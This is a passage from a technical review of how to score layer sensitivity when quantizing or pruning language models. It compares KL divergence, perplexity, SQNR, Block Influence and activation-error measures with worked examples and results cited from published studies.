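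Now suppose that each token $x_t$ is a random draw from $p_t$. The expected value of each term is then $\sum_v p_t(v)\log\big(p_t(v)/q_t(v)\big)$, which is the KL at that position. Over a long text the average settles at the mean KL, and taking exponentials gives

$$\text{PPL}(q) = \text{PPL}(p)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big).$$

Under this condition, the two measures would rank layers identically. But the condition is that the text follows the intact model's own predictions, as it would if the model had written it by sampling. People wrote the texts that researchers normally use. If the true frequencies of the next token are $r(v)$, the expected rise in loss at a position is

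$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \sum_v \big(r(v)-p(v)\big)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The second term is zero when $r$ equals $p$, and otherwise it can be positive or negative. If A, B and C occur 50%, 40% and 10% of the time in the example above, the altered model's average loss is 0.085 nats lower than the intact model's and its perplexity is 8% lower, while KL is still 0.027.

For a small change to the model, the second term shrinks in proportion to the change, while KL shrinks with its square. The mismatch between model and text should therefore matter most when the damage is slight. Measurements by llama.cpp on Wikipedia text are consistent with this, though they cover versions of LLaMA-3-8B with all layers quantized, not single layers.

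| Version | Log of perplexity ratio | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 0.0035 | 0.0055 |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 0.448 | 0.445 |

If the formula held exactly, the two columns would match. They nearly do at 2 bits, but at 8 bits KL is about three times the log ratio. Part of the 8-bit gap arises because the program stores the intact model's outputs at reduced precision, which by itself produces a KL of 0.0006. On LLaMA-2-7B at 8 bits, KL is smaller than the log ratio, at 0.0004 compared with 0.0007.

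Perplexity and KL divergence can rank two versions of a model in opposite orders even when the damage is moderate. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured both for 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has a perplexity of 11.66 when intact. Simply rounding each weight raised perplexity to 13.23. GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for rounding, raised it slightly more, to 13.32, but had the lower KL divergence, 0.136 compared with 0.157 for simple rounding.

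KL is also much less noisy than perplexity. For the 8-bit LLaMA-3-8B, llama.cpp reports a perplexity increase of 0.0027 with an uncertainty of 0.0010, or 38% of the value, while the uncertainty in KL is 0.4% of its value. KL is less noisy because it averages over every possible token at each position, whereas perplexity uses only the token that occurred.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of the logits

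Some researchers skip probabilities and compare the logits. The signal-to-quantization-noise ratio, or SQNR, divides the total squared size of the intact logits $z$ by that of the error in the altered logits $z'$, and expresses the result in decibels:

$$\text{SQNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_v z_v^2}{\sum_v (z'_v - z_v)^2}.$$

A high ratio means a small error, so the layer with the lowest ratio ranks as the most sensitive.

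This ratio penalizes some logit errors that don't affect the model's probabilities. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every $e^{z_v}$ by $e^c$, and this factor cancels when the model converts logits to probabilities. For example, adding 1 to each of the logits 4, 2 and 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so KL is zero, but SQNR drops to 8.2 decibels. Changing the logits to 5, 1 and 0 instead shifts the probabilities considerably and gives a KL of 0.13, yet SQNR wrongly ranks this change as less damaging, at 10 decibels.

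An approximation in Felicio's paper shows why KL avoids the problem. For a small shift $\Delta z$ in the logits,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z),$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability under the intact model. A constant shift has no variance. Errors in the logits of very unlikely tokens also count for little, whereas SQNR counts them in full.

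How much this matters in practice depends on the errors that quantization makes. Researchers tested this in 2026 on four Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention, and on Hymba and Zamba, two hybrids that combine the two. They quantized one component at a time and compared each score's ranking with the ranking by perplexity. The components were apparently smaller than whole layers, since the reported p-values for Mamba-1.4B imply about 190 of them, or four for each of its 48 layers. The table gives Kendall's tau, with the two directions of KL labelled as in the original results. The "teacher" is the intact model and the "student" is the quantized one.

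| Model | SQNR | KL, student→teacher | KL, teacher→student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.70 | 0.84 | −0.20 |
| Mamba-380M | 0.73 | 0.79 | −0.23 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| Mamba2-130M | 0.49 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Hymba | 0.71 | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| Zamba | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.79 | −0.13 |

On average, the better version of KL agrees with perplexity better than SQNR does, but much of the difference comes from one model, Mamba2-130M. Without it, the averages are 0.79 for KL and 0.76 for SQNR. On both hybrids, the only models here with attention, SQNR agreed with perplexity slightly better than KL did. The constant-shift argument is sound, but these results give little reason to expect a large benefit from KL in an ordinary transformer.

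The last column is unexpected. According to the formula in the previous section, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, with the intact model first, is the direction that should track perplexity. "Teacher→student" most naturally means this direction, but it is the one that failed.

The labels may be reversed. The researchers' scripts label the chosen score "student to teacher". In PyTorch, the software library used for most of this work, the standard KL function takes the student's log-probabilities as its first argument and the teacher's probabilities as its second. Yang and colleagues explain that the function uses the second argument as the reference, so here it computes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$. If the researchers named the score after the order of the arguments, the label would be backwards and the tau of 0.79 would belong to the direction that the theory favours.

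Renaming the columns would not explain why they differ so much. For small changes the two directions of KL are nearly equal, as in the three-token example, where they are 0.027 and 0.029. Most components should therefore rank about the same either way, unless quantizing them did severe damage. The researchers also tried the change in cross-entropy as a score, and its average tau with perplexity was −0.06. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so on the same text the tau should be exactly 1. The cross-entropy score must come from different text or a different calculation, or contain an error, and the same fault could explain the failed KL column. Until someone finds the cause, the KL column is poor evidence that the direction of KL matters.

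The KL ranking was still useful. When the researchers kept the most sensitive components of Mamba-130M at 16 bits, the model took up 136 MB and had a perplexity of 21.61, almost the same as the intact model's 21.59. With everything stored at 8 bits, it took up 126 MB and had a perplexity of 25.32. The benefit was slight on Mamba-1.4B, where perplexity was 11.22 with the sensitive components at 16 bits and 11.25 with everything at 8 bits.

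### Small differences and rounding error

Mild quantization of a single layer barely changes a model's output, so the KL scores for all the layers can be tiny and close together. Yang and colleagues quantized each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 8 bits, one at a time, and measured KL on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. The scores ranged from 0.000036 to 0.00026.

Rounding errors can easily distort such small values, because KL is a sum of positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. If the altered probabilities in the three-token example were 0.6993, 0.2007 and 0.1, the two nonzero terms would be about +0.00070 and −0.00070, and their sum only 0.0000016. An error of half a percent in either term would be larger than the sum. FP16, a common 16-bit number format, can introduce larger errors than that, because it stores the logarithm of 0.7 in steps of about 0.00024, while the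 two logarithms compared for token A differ by only 0.001.

In FP16, PyTorch's standard function gave a negative average KL for 24 of the 28 layers, although KL cannot be negative. Setting negative scores to zero, the usual advice, would have made those 24 layers indistinguishable. The unaltered scores still ranked the layers fairly well, with 19 of the 378 pairs in the wrong order and a tau of 0.90 with the accurate ranking. Because the errors all had the same sign, they may have partly cancelled when layers were compared.

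Other ways of computing KL did worse. One option in the same function reported zero for every layer. The most harmful was a second PyTorch function run in BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits than FP16. It reversed the order of 158 pairs of layers, and tau fell to 0.16. Yang and colleagues then used each ranking to choose eight layers to keep at 16 bits while quantizing the others to 8. They kept layers 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 19, 26 and 27 when using the accurate ranking, but 1, 2, 6, 9, 15, 22, 26 and 27 when using the BF16 ranking, so half of the BF16 choices were wrong. On fresh text, the model based on the BF16 ranking had a true KL 9.8% higher than the model based on the accurate one. Its perplexity was 0.009 lower, so checking perplexity alone would not have revealed the mistake.

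That is the worst result, and the most common FP16 setting still selected the right eight layers. Several other settings made one substitution, protecting layer 25 instead of layer 5. This raised the true KL by 0.9% on the text used for the ranking but lowered it by 0.25% on fresh text. Even the accurate ranking had little basis for its last choice, layer 5 over layer 23, because their scores differed by only 0.5%. The 20 unprotected layers all scored between 0.000036 and 0.000058, so their exact order is weak evidence of how much the model depends on each.

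Using 32-bit numbers solves the numerical problem. With them, every method that Yang and colleagues tried put all 28 layers in the right order. Quantizing to 4 bits also made the ranking more robust, because the scores were about a hundred times larger, and the standard function in FP16 put only one pair out of order.

More precise arithmetic would not make a perplexity ranking of the 8-bit layers reliable. By Felicio's approximation, the change in loss at a single token has a variance of about twice the KL. For a layer with a KL of 0.00005, the standard deviation is therefore about 0.01 nats per token. Averaging over 16,384 independent tokens reduces the random error to about 0.00008, which is still larger than the expected rise in loss of 0.00005.

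## Is a layer unimportant if it barely changes its input?

Block Influence (BI) scores a layer by how much it changes the hidden state, without removing the layer. Men and colleagues introduced it with their pruning method ShortGPT, and Garcia calls it the most widely used metric for pruning layers. It often identifies layers that can be removed, but some layers with very low scores are essential.

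### Block Influence and its relatives

The BI of layer $l$ is

$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h^{(l)} \cdot h^{(l+1)}}{\|h^{(l)}\|\,\|h^{(l+1)}\|}\right],$$

where the average runs over the tokens of the calibration text. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so a layer that returns its input unchanged has a BI of 0.

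Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. A layer receives (4, 3) and adds (−1, 1), which gives (3, 4). The dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and BI is 0.04. The table includes three other cases and two related scores.

| Input | Update | Output | BI | Angular distance | Relative size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
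| (4, 3) | (−1, 1) | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (8, 6) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (1, 7) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (40, 30) | (−3, 4) | (37, 34) | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

Angular distance is the angle between the two states divided by 180 degrees. For a single token, it always ranks layers in the same order as BI, because both depend only on the angle. The relative size of the update is its length divided by the length of the input. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) uses this measure. Men and colleagues tested a version that divides by the length of the output instead and found it highly competitive with BI.

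Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, apply angular distance to a run of $n$ consecutive layers:

$$d(l, n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h^{(l)} \cdot h^{(l+n)}}{\|h^{(l)}\|\,\|h^{(l+n)}\|}\right).$$

One pruning method measures the distance between the hidden states before and after a run of layers, averages it over many texts, and removes the run with the smallest distance. It uses the last token of each text because only that token's hidden state depends on the whole text. LLM-Streamline, the default pruning criterion in *Ghosted Layers* (2026), works the same way but uses cosine similarity. Scoring a whole run can give a different answer from scoring its layers separately. Five layers that each turn the hidden state by 10 degrees could turn it by 50 degrees in total, or their turns could cancel out and leave it almost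 where it started.

### Why a small change might make a layer removable

If layer $l$ returned its input, skipping it would change nothing. Gromov and colleagues extended this reasoning to layers that change their input slightly. Without layer $l$, the next layer receives $h^{(l)}$ instead of $h^{(l+1)}$. If the two are close, the next layer's output should change little, and so should the outputs of later layers. The researchers also expected removing an early layer to do more harm than removing a late one, because the error passes through more layers.

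A layer that barely changes its input can still be important, because similar inputs don't always produce similar outputs. A later layer can respond strongly to a small change in its input, and BI uses no information about later layers.

### Why late layers score low

In a model with pre-normalization, BI tends to fall with depth even if every layer adds an update of the same size. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why with a short calculation. If the residual stream is a sum of $L$ independent updates of length 1, its expected squared length is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. Another update of length 1, at right angles to the stream, makes the length $\sqrt{L+1}$. The layer's BI is then

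$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}} \approx \frac{1}{2L}.$$

This is 0.29 after one earlier update, 0.11 after four and 0.016 after 31. The last two rows of the table show the same effect. One update turns a short vector by 45 degrees but turns a vector ten times as long by less than 6 degrees.

Pre-normalization rescales each sublayer's input to a standard size, so the sublayer's updates don't automatically grow with the norm (length) of the residual stream. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) points out that most models train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The paper adds that the rescaling removes the norm from the layer's input, so the layer can't adjust its update to each token's norm.

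Men and colleagues derived a similar result for untrained models. They also trained 32-layer models with pre-normalization and with the older post-normalization, and found that layers' outputs were more similar to their inputs with pre-normalization. The decline in trained models is not always smooth. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the relative size of the updates was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

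A low score late in the stack is therefore partly a result of the layer's position. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) shows how strong this effect is. The paper's measure, effective depth, would be 32 for a 32-layer model whose hidden states were all unrelated, and 1 if they were all equivalent. If every layer added an update unrelated to all the others, effective depth would be $2L/(L+1)$ for $L$ layers, or only 1.94 for 32 layers. So hidden states can be very similar even when every layer contributes something new. Fifteen of the sixteen models measured in the paper scored below the value for unrelated updates, largely because real updates are correlated.

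There is also evidence that many late layers do less. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12 to 32 layers and found that deep layers tended towards returning their input unchanged. They also replaced each layer with its best linear approximation. For 14 layers in the 32-layer model, this raised the loss by no more than 10%, the threshold for counting a layer as effective. But a linear layer can still be useful, and the 32-layer model had a slightly lower perplexity than the 12-layer one (13.47 compared with 13.72).

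### What ShortGPT achieved

ShortGPT computes BI for every layer on a set of books, then deletes the layers with the lowest scores, without retraining. In 2024 Men and colleagues used it to remove about a quarter of the parameters from four models. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks, along with those of LaCo, an earlier method that merges similar layers.

| Model | Layers removed | Intact | ShortGPT | LaCo |
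|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 | 55.1 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 9 | 57.7 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 10 | 62.3 | 54.4 | 53.4 |

The pruned models kept 85 to 92% of their original averages. These percentages somewhat understate the damage, because the intact Llama-2-7B already scored at about the level of guessing on two of the benchmarks, so pruning could hardly lower those scores. Llama-2-7B also lost almost all of its ability to write one-sentence summaries, which the average doesn't show. Its score on XSum, which tests this ability, fell from 19.4 to 0.7, while its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. In a quantized version of the model, removing nine layers left the MMLU score unchanged at about 43 but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

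ShortGPT removed nine layers from Llama-2-7B, layers 21 to 29, which are near the end. We would expect roughly this choice from the growth of the residual stream, so the results don't show how much BI improves on a simple rule of removing late layers but keeping the last few.

Men and colleagues also claimed that BI tracks the damage from removing single layers. As evidence, they plotted BI and perplexity after removal and described the correlation as positive, but they gave no coefficient. Hinostroza and colleagues, among others, later found weak to moderate correlations.

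### What the angle leaves out

BI ignores changes in length. In the second row of the first table, the update doubles the hidden state and BI is zero. *FinerCut* (2024), another pruning method, makes the same objection to angular distance and tries Euclidean distance as an alternative. Doubling the hidden state's length has little effect on what the next layer computes, because that layer rescales its input. But it roughly halves the angle by which each later update can turn the hidden state.

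This omission probably matters most in late layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that, in most of the models it covers, updates are nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers and point increasingly along it in later layers. In those later layers, a growing part of each update therefore changes the stream's length, which BI does not measure.

BI also ignores which way the state turns. Suppose the state is two numbers, and the model answers "yes" if the first is larger and "no" otherwise. Turning (4, 3) to (3, 4) changes the answer from yes to no. Turning it by the same angle in the other direction gives (4.68, 1.76), and the answer stays yes. BI is 0.04 in both cases.

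Finally, BI doesn't measure what happens to the change afterwards. Late layers can matter even when few other layers use their results. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B on mathematical word problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the updates of the layers after it. But for the token being predicted, these late layers were as important to the output as the early ones. In other cases, later layers greatly amplify a small change.

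### A proof that the lowest-scoring layer can be essential

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that a low BI guarantees nothing about the damage from removal. Their Theorem 1 starts with any set of labelled texts without duplicates and any positive number $\epsilon$, however small. It states that there is a decoder-only transformer with these properties:

- It labels every text correctly.
- One of its middle layers has a BI of $\epsilon$, and every other layer has a higher score.
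- With that layer removed, it labels every text wrongly.

Pruning by BI would therefore delete this layer first. The proof builds such a model by hand, and a version with three layers and a three-number hidden state shows how it works. The output step compares the first two numbers and ignores the third. The model outputs the correct label, A, if the first number is larger than the second.

| Stage | Update | Hidden state | BI of the layer |
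|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (0, 1, 0) | |
| First layer | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| Middle layer | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| Last layer | (10, 0, −10) | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

The last layer multiplies the first number by ten and adds the result to the stream. With all three layers in place, the first number ends at 11 and the model correctly answers A. Without the middle layer, the first number is still 0, so the last layer adds 0 to it. The final state is then (0, 1, 0), and the model wrongly answers B.

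In this construction, the middle layer makes a small change that the last layer amplifies. The first layer adds 10 to the third number, which the output ignores, and the last layer subtracts the 10 again. This gives both layers high scores without affecting the answer. Replacing the 10s with larger numbers brings the middle layer's BI as close to zero as desired. The full proof uses more dimensions to handle more labels and sets the normalization parameters so that the rescaling cancels out.

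The theorem rules out any general guarantee that a layer is safe to remove if its BI is below some threshold. Such a guarantee would need extra assumptions about the later layers. But the theorem only shows that there are models in which removing a low-BI layer is unsafe. Nobody trained the model in the proof, and the proof gives no reason to think that training often produces models like it.

### Two trained models where BI fails

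A milder version of the problem occurs in practice with OLMo's layer 16. Its BI is very low, yet removing it cuts accuracy by 66% on average. Hinostroza and colleagues count only accuracy above the level of guessing, so on questions with four options, a 66% drop would take a model from 75% correct to 42%. This result is consistent with amplification by later layers, but it doesn't identify which layers are responsible.

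In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the problem affects a group of layers. Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, removed the model's 48 layers one at a time. Layers from roughly 20 to 28 have similar inputs and outputs, so BI selects some of them for pruning, yet removing one can multiply perplexity by up to 20. These are also the layers where the model's next-token predictions first become readable in its hidden states.

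Lemoi and colleagues propose measuring the angle at the output instead of at the layer. They use the Jacobian lens, a matrix $J_l$ that estimates how a small change at layer $l$ affects the final hidden state, averaged over many texts. Multiplying a layer's input and output by this matrix before taking the cosine gives a new score,

$$\text{J-BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(J_l h^{(l)},\, J_l h^{(l+1)}\big)\big].$$

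A second version continues to the logits, so it also drops any dimension that doesn't affect the output. In the three-layer example, a small change in the first number grows 11-fold by the end, so the first version raises the middle layer's score from 0.005 to 0.33. That score is still the lowest of the three because the first version also counts the other layers' changes to the third number. With the second version, the three layers score 0, 0.91 and 0.23, and the middle layer correctly ranks first.

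On real models, the first version was more reliable than the second for accuracy. The table compares the first version with BI after eight layers are removed, with accuracy averaged over up to 18 tasks.

| Model | Accuracy: intact | BI | J-BI | Perplexity: intact | BI | J-BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 38.2% | 44.7% | 13.2 | 202 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 30.9% | 37.9% | 8.8 | 4,204 | 35.8 |
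| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0% | 31.3% | 50.6% | 33.4 | 1.58 million | 72.5 |

The gain is largest on Gemma, where using J-BI avoids the sensitive middle layers. On the other two models, six of the eight layers chosen were the same with either score. Lemoi and colleagues suggest that Gemma's design may explain the difference, since only every sixth layer attends to the whole text and the others attend to a limited window. They tested only one model with this design, so this is a guess.

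They also ranked layers by the estimated size of their effect on the output, without using the angle. This did worse than BI on accuracy for all three models because it selected early layers for removal, which is very damaging. The lens is a linear approximation for small changes, and removing an early layer causes a large one.

### The case for BI

BI's main advantage is speed, since a single run scores every layer. Hinostroza and colleagues timed several methods for pruning 25% of LLaMA-3-8B on one NVIDIA L40S graphics card, recomputing the scores after each removal. Averaged over four calibration sets, cosine similarity took 8.64 minutes, removing layers and measuring accuracy took 4.60 hours (about 32 times as long), and measuring perplexity instead took 4.62 hours. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they estimate that pruning half the layers by accuracy would take 1.1 to 8.5 days on two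 H100 cards, depending on the calibration set.

BI also needs only text, not correct answers, and slower scores are not always better. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3-8B using a mixture of data from eight benchmarks. The pruned model averaged 60.1% when layers were chosen by cosine similarity, 47.1% by perplexity and 65.0% by accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the intact model.

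## What does activation error reveal about a layer?

Quantizing or pruning a layer changes the hidden states it passes on. Activation error measures this change as the distance between the intact model's activations and the altered model's, at the same depth and on the same text. BI is calculated from the intact model alone. A layer can transform its input a great deal and still tolerate rounding well, so the two scores may disagree.

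### Error at the layer and error at the output

Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so an error of length 1 may be large early in the model and negligible near the end. For this reason Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, divide the error by the length of the intact state. If $\hat h^{(l)}$ is the altered model's hidden state, the relative error is

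$$R_l = \frac{\|\hat h^{(l)} - h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}.$$

If the intact state is (4, 3) and the altered one is (4, 3.5), the error has length 0.5 and the state has length 5, so the relative error is 10%.

Researchers can measure the error right after the altered layer or at the end of the model. Only the second measurement includes what the later layers do to the error. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MXSens*, use it to decide where a quantized model needs more bits. They quantize one weight matrix at a time, run the model on 128 text samples, and add up the squared differences from the intact model's final output. LLaMA-2-7B has seven such matrices in each of its 32 layers, so this takes 224 altered runs. The intact output is the same in every comparison, so dividing by its size wouldn't change the ranking. (For the same reason, ranking by the SQNR of the logits over a whole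 text amounts to ranking by their squared error.)

In LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the early layers were the most sensitive. Errors from early layers grew as they passed through the model, while errors from late layers had few layers left to affect. In Qwen1.5-7B, the middle layers were the most sensitive.

Harma and colleagues then gave more 6-bit columns to the matrices with higher scores. LLaMA-3-8B reached a perplexity of 7.63 with weights and activations at about 4 bits, compared with 8.11 for the better of two other methods and 6.13 for the intact model. The methods also differ in number format and in how they treat individual columns, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the layer scores.

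### Small errors that do great harm

The length of an error doesn't measure its direction. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) showed how much direction can matter by keeping only the directions in which the hidden states in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-2 vary most.

| Directions kept | Variance discarded | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 0 | 47 |
| 256 | about 0.1% | 145 |
| 64 | about 1% | 524 |
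| 8 | about 5% | 3,441 |

Discarding a thousandth of the variance tripled perplexity. Salfati suggests that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. But in Salfati's noise tests, the model was roughly equally sensitive to every direction, so by that formula the high-variance directions would matter most. A simpler explanation is that a few directions with very large values dominate the total, so an error can be small compared with the total and still erase everything in the other directions.

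Reducing a layer's own error can make the model worse. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* describes a version of Mistral-7B quantized to an average of 4.3 bits per weight, with six of the seven matrices in layer 0 at only 2 bits. The researchers fine-tuned the quantized weights to make each layer's attention better match the original. Only layer 0's quantized weights changed. The mismatch in that layer fell by a factor of 4.6, but the model's perplexity rose from 7.4 to 239.5. A check on held-out text missed the problem because it measured the same local mismatch.

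This was an extreme case, since the quantized weights of layer 0 were further from the originals than zeros would have been. The same kind of fine-tuning usually helped when the researchers quantized only the attention matrices of GPT-2. At 4 bits, the fine-tuning moved the weights 19% further from their original values but cut the error in the attention output by 33%, and perplexity improved. Error in a layer's output was a better guide to perplexity there than error in its weights.

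### How an error grows or shrinks

Basu and colleagues follow an error through the model with the squared relative error, $V_l = R_l^2$. Their measure $\rho$ is the ratio of $V$ after a layer to $V$ before it. With $e^{(l)}$ for the error in the state that enters layer $l$,

$$\rho_l = \frac{V_{l+1}}{V_l} = \underbrace{\frac{\|e^{(l+1)}\|^2}{\|e^{(l)}\|^2}}_{\text{error growth}} \div \underbrace{\frac{\|h^{(l+1)}\|^2}{\|h^{(l)}\|^2}}_{\text{state growth}}.$$

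A value below 1 means that the relative error shrinks, which can happen even when the error vector grows, as long as the hidden state grows faster.

In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, for example, the squared length of the hidden state grows 123-fold and $\rho$ is 0.25, so the squared length of the error must grow about 0.25 × 123 = 31-fold. The error itself becomes 5.5 times as long and the state 11 times as long, so an error of 1% at the input is 0.5% at the output. The relative error shrinks because the layer adds a much larger update to the state, even though it does not remove the error.

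The fraction of an error that reaches the output is the product of the $\rho$ values of all the layers it still has to pass through. The intermediate values of $V$ cancel, which leaves the final $V$ divided by the initial one. Here is a shortened chain of four layers with ratios of 0.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.65. The first and last are typical of the two ends of GPT-2 Small, and the middle two are invented.

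| Where the error enters | Product of remaining ratios | Relative error left at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.13 | 36% |
| After the first layer | 0.53 | 73% |
| After the third layer | 0.65 | 81% |
| After the last layer | 1 | 100% |

The last column is the square root of the product because $V$ is a squared error. In LLaMA-2-7B, the early layers instead amplify the error. Layer 0 has a ratio of 9.41 and layer 1 has a ratio of 1.13, so a 1% error in the embedding grows to about 3.3% after two layers.

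Basu and colleagues use these products to explain why compressing early layers does the most harm, but for GPT-2 Small the products imply the opposite. Every ratio they measured in that model was below 1, so an error from an early layer should shrink more than one from a late layer. They also calculated an error budget for each layer, one divided by the product of the later ratios, to measure how much error the layer can tolerate. Compression should do the most damage in layers with the smallest budgets, but the rank correlation between budget and damage was +0.85. They acknowledge that this figure is partly due to the extreme sensitivity of the earliest layers.

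The size of the initial error probably matters more. Since the state becomes 11 times as long in layer 0, nearly all of the layer's output is its own update. If compression produces an error half as long as that update, the relative error is about 50%. In a late layer whose update is a fifth as long as the state, an error half as long as the update gives a relative error of 10%. Later layers would have to shrink the layer 0 error five times as much as the late layer's error to make the two equal. Salfati's measurements on GPT-2 fit a mixture of both effects. Reducing a single layer to 2 bits gave a KL divergence at the output of 3 to 4.5 for layers 0 to 2 and about 0.25 for layers 7 to 10. The divergence rose again to 1.1 for layer 11, which has no later layers to dilute its error.

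Basu and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the products. When they compressed one component at a time, the product of the later ratios had a rank correlation of −0.44 with a CKA-based measure of how far the model's representations drifted, while a layer's own ratio had almost no correlation (−0.07). CKA is a similarity score that falls as drift increases, so the negative sign fits the theory if the correlation is with CKA itself.

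The ratios are also noisy. The largest one in a model varies between 1.1 and 1.7 from run to run. They are measured by adding random noise to the embedding, whereas the error from a compressed layer may point in quite different directions. Comparing models by their ratios also works poorly. Pruning half the weights multiplied perplexity by 120 in GPT-2 Small, where every ratio is below 1, but only by 11 in Mistral-7B, where 14 of the 31 ratios are 1 or higher. Basu and colleagues also use $\rho$ to choose which layers to remove, and on LLaMA-2-7B it selects quite different layers from BI.

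### Do later layers absorb errors?

Jing and colleagues added noise at each layer of LLaMA-2-7B in turn and measured the resulting error after the last layer. Their absorption coefficient is the relative error after the last layer divided by the relative error where the noise entered, averaged over a set of texts. For a single text, the coefficient is the square root of the product of the later $\rho$ values, measured with noise added at the layer being tested instead of at the embedding.

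With 1% noise, about the size of the error that pruning causes, the relative error usually grew if it entered at an early layer and shrank if it entered at a middle or late one. Layers only a few positions apart could differ substantially. With 0.01% noise, the error grew no matter which layer it entered at.

Growth of the hidden state can reduce the relative error and turn an altered state back towards the intact one, even if no layer repairs the error. Suppose the intact state is (10, 0), the altered one is (10, 1), and a layer adds (10, 0) to each. The relative error falls from 10% to 5% and the cosine distance between the two states falls from 0.0050 to 0.0012, but the error is still (0, 1). Jing and colleagues see both effects and conclude that later layers actively repair large errors, but these effects aren't enough to show repair.

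State growth can't explain why tiny errors behave differently, since the intact state grows by the same amount whatever the noise. Jing and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear parts of the network, such as normalization, which respond differently to large and small changes. Rounding is another possible cause, because they report using FP16 arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.05 to 0.1%, several times the size of the smaller noise. Rounding could add a little new error at every layer, enough to swamp an error of 0.01% but not one of 1%. It would also produce the smooth transition between the two regimes that they say rules out numerical artifacts. Repeating the test with 32-bit numbers would help show whether rounding is responsible. In GPT-2 Small, Basu and colleagues found much the same pattern of shrinking for errors from 0.1% to 10%.

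Whatever its cause, the coefficient contains useful information. Jing and colleagues used it to adjust OWL and AlphaPruning, two methods that decide what share of each layer's weights to prune. The adjustment moves some of the pruning from layers whose errors grow to layers whose errors shrink. As a control, they also tried random adjustments. These are the perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, which starts at 5.12:

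| Method | Weights pruned | Unadjusted | Adjusted by absorption | Adjusted at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL | 60% | 9.18 | 9.02 | 9.17 |
| OWL | 70% | 30.55 | 23.19 | 36.72 |
| AlphaPruning | 60% | 9.81 | 9.18 | 9.90 |
| AlphaPruning | 70% | 31.76 | 29.98 | 32.96 |

The strength of the adjustment was tuned on WikiText-2 perplexity, which is also the test measure. The random adjustments had the same advantage but did not help much. The benefit varies between models. On LLaMA-2-13B, with the same pruning rule and 70% of the weights removed, the adjustment made both methods slightly worse.

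### The linearity theorem

A layer's error matters because of its effect on the output, and for small errors there is a simple approximation of that effect. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derived it for errors in the weights, not the activations. For weight matrix $l$, let $t_l^2$ be the expected squared error in the weights divided by their squared size:

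$$t_l^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat W_l - W_l\|^2}{\|W_l\|^2}.$$

The theorem states that if all these errors are small, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{PPL}(\hat W)\big] \approx \text{PPL}(W) + \sum_l \alpha_l\, t_l^2.$$

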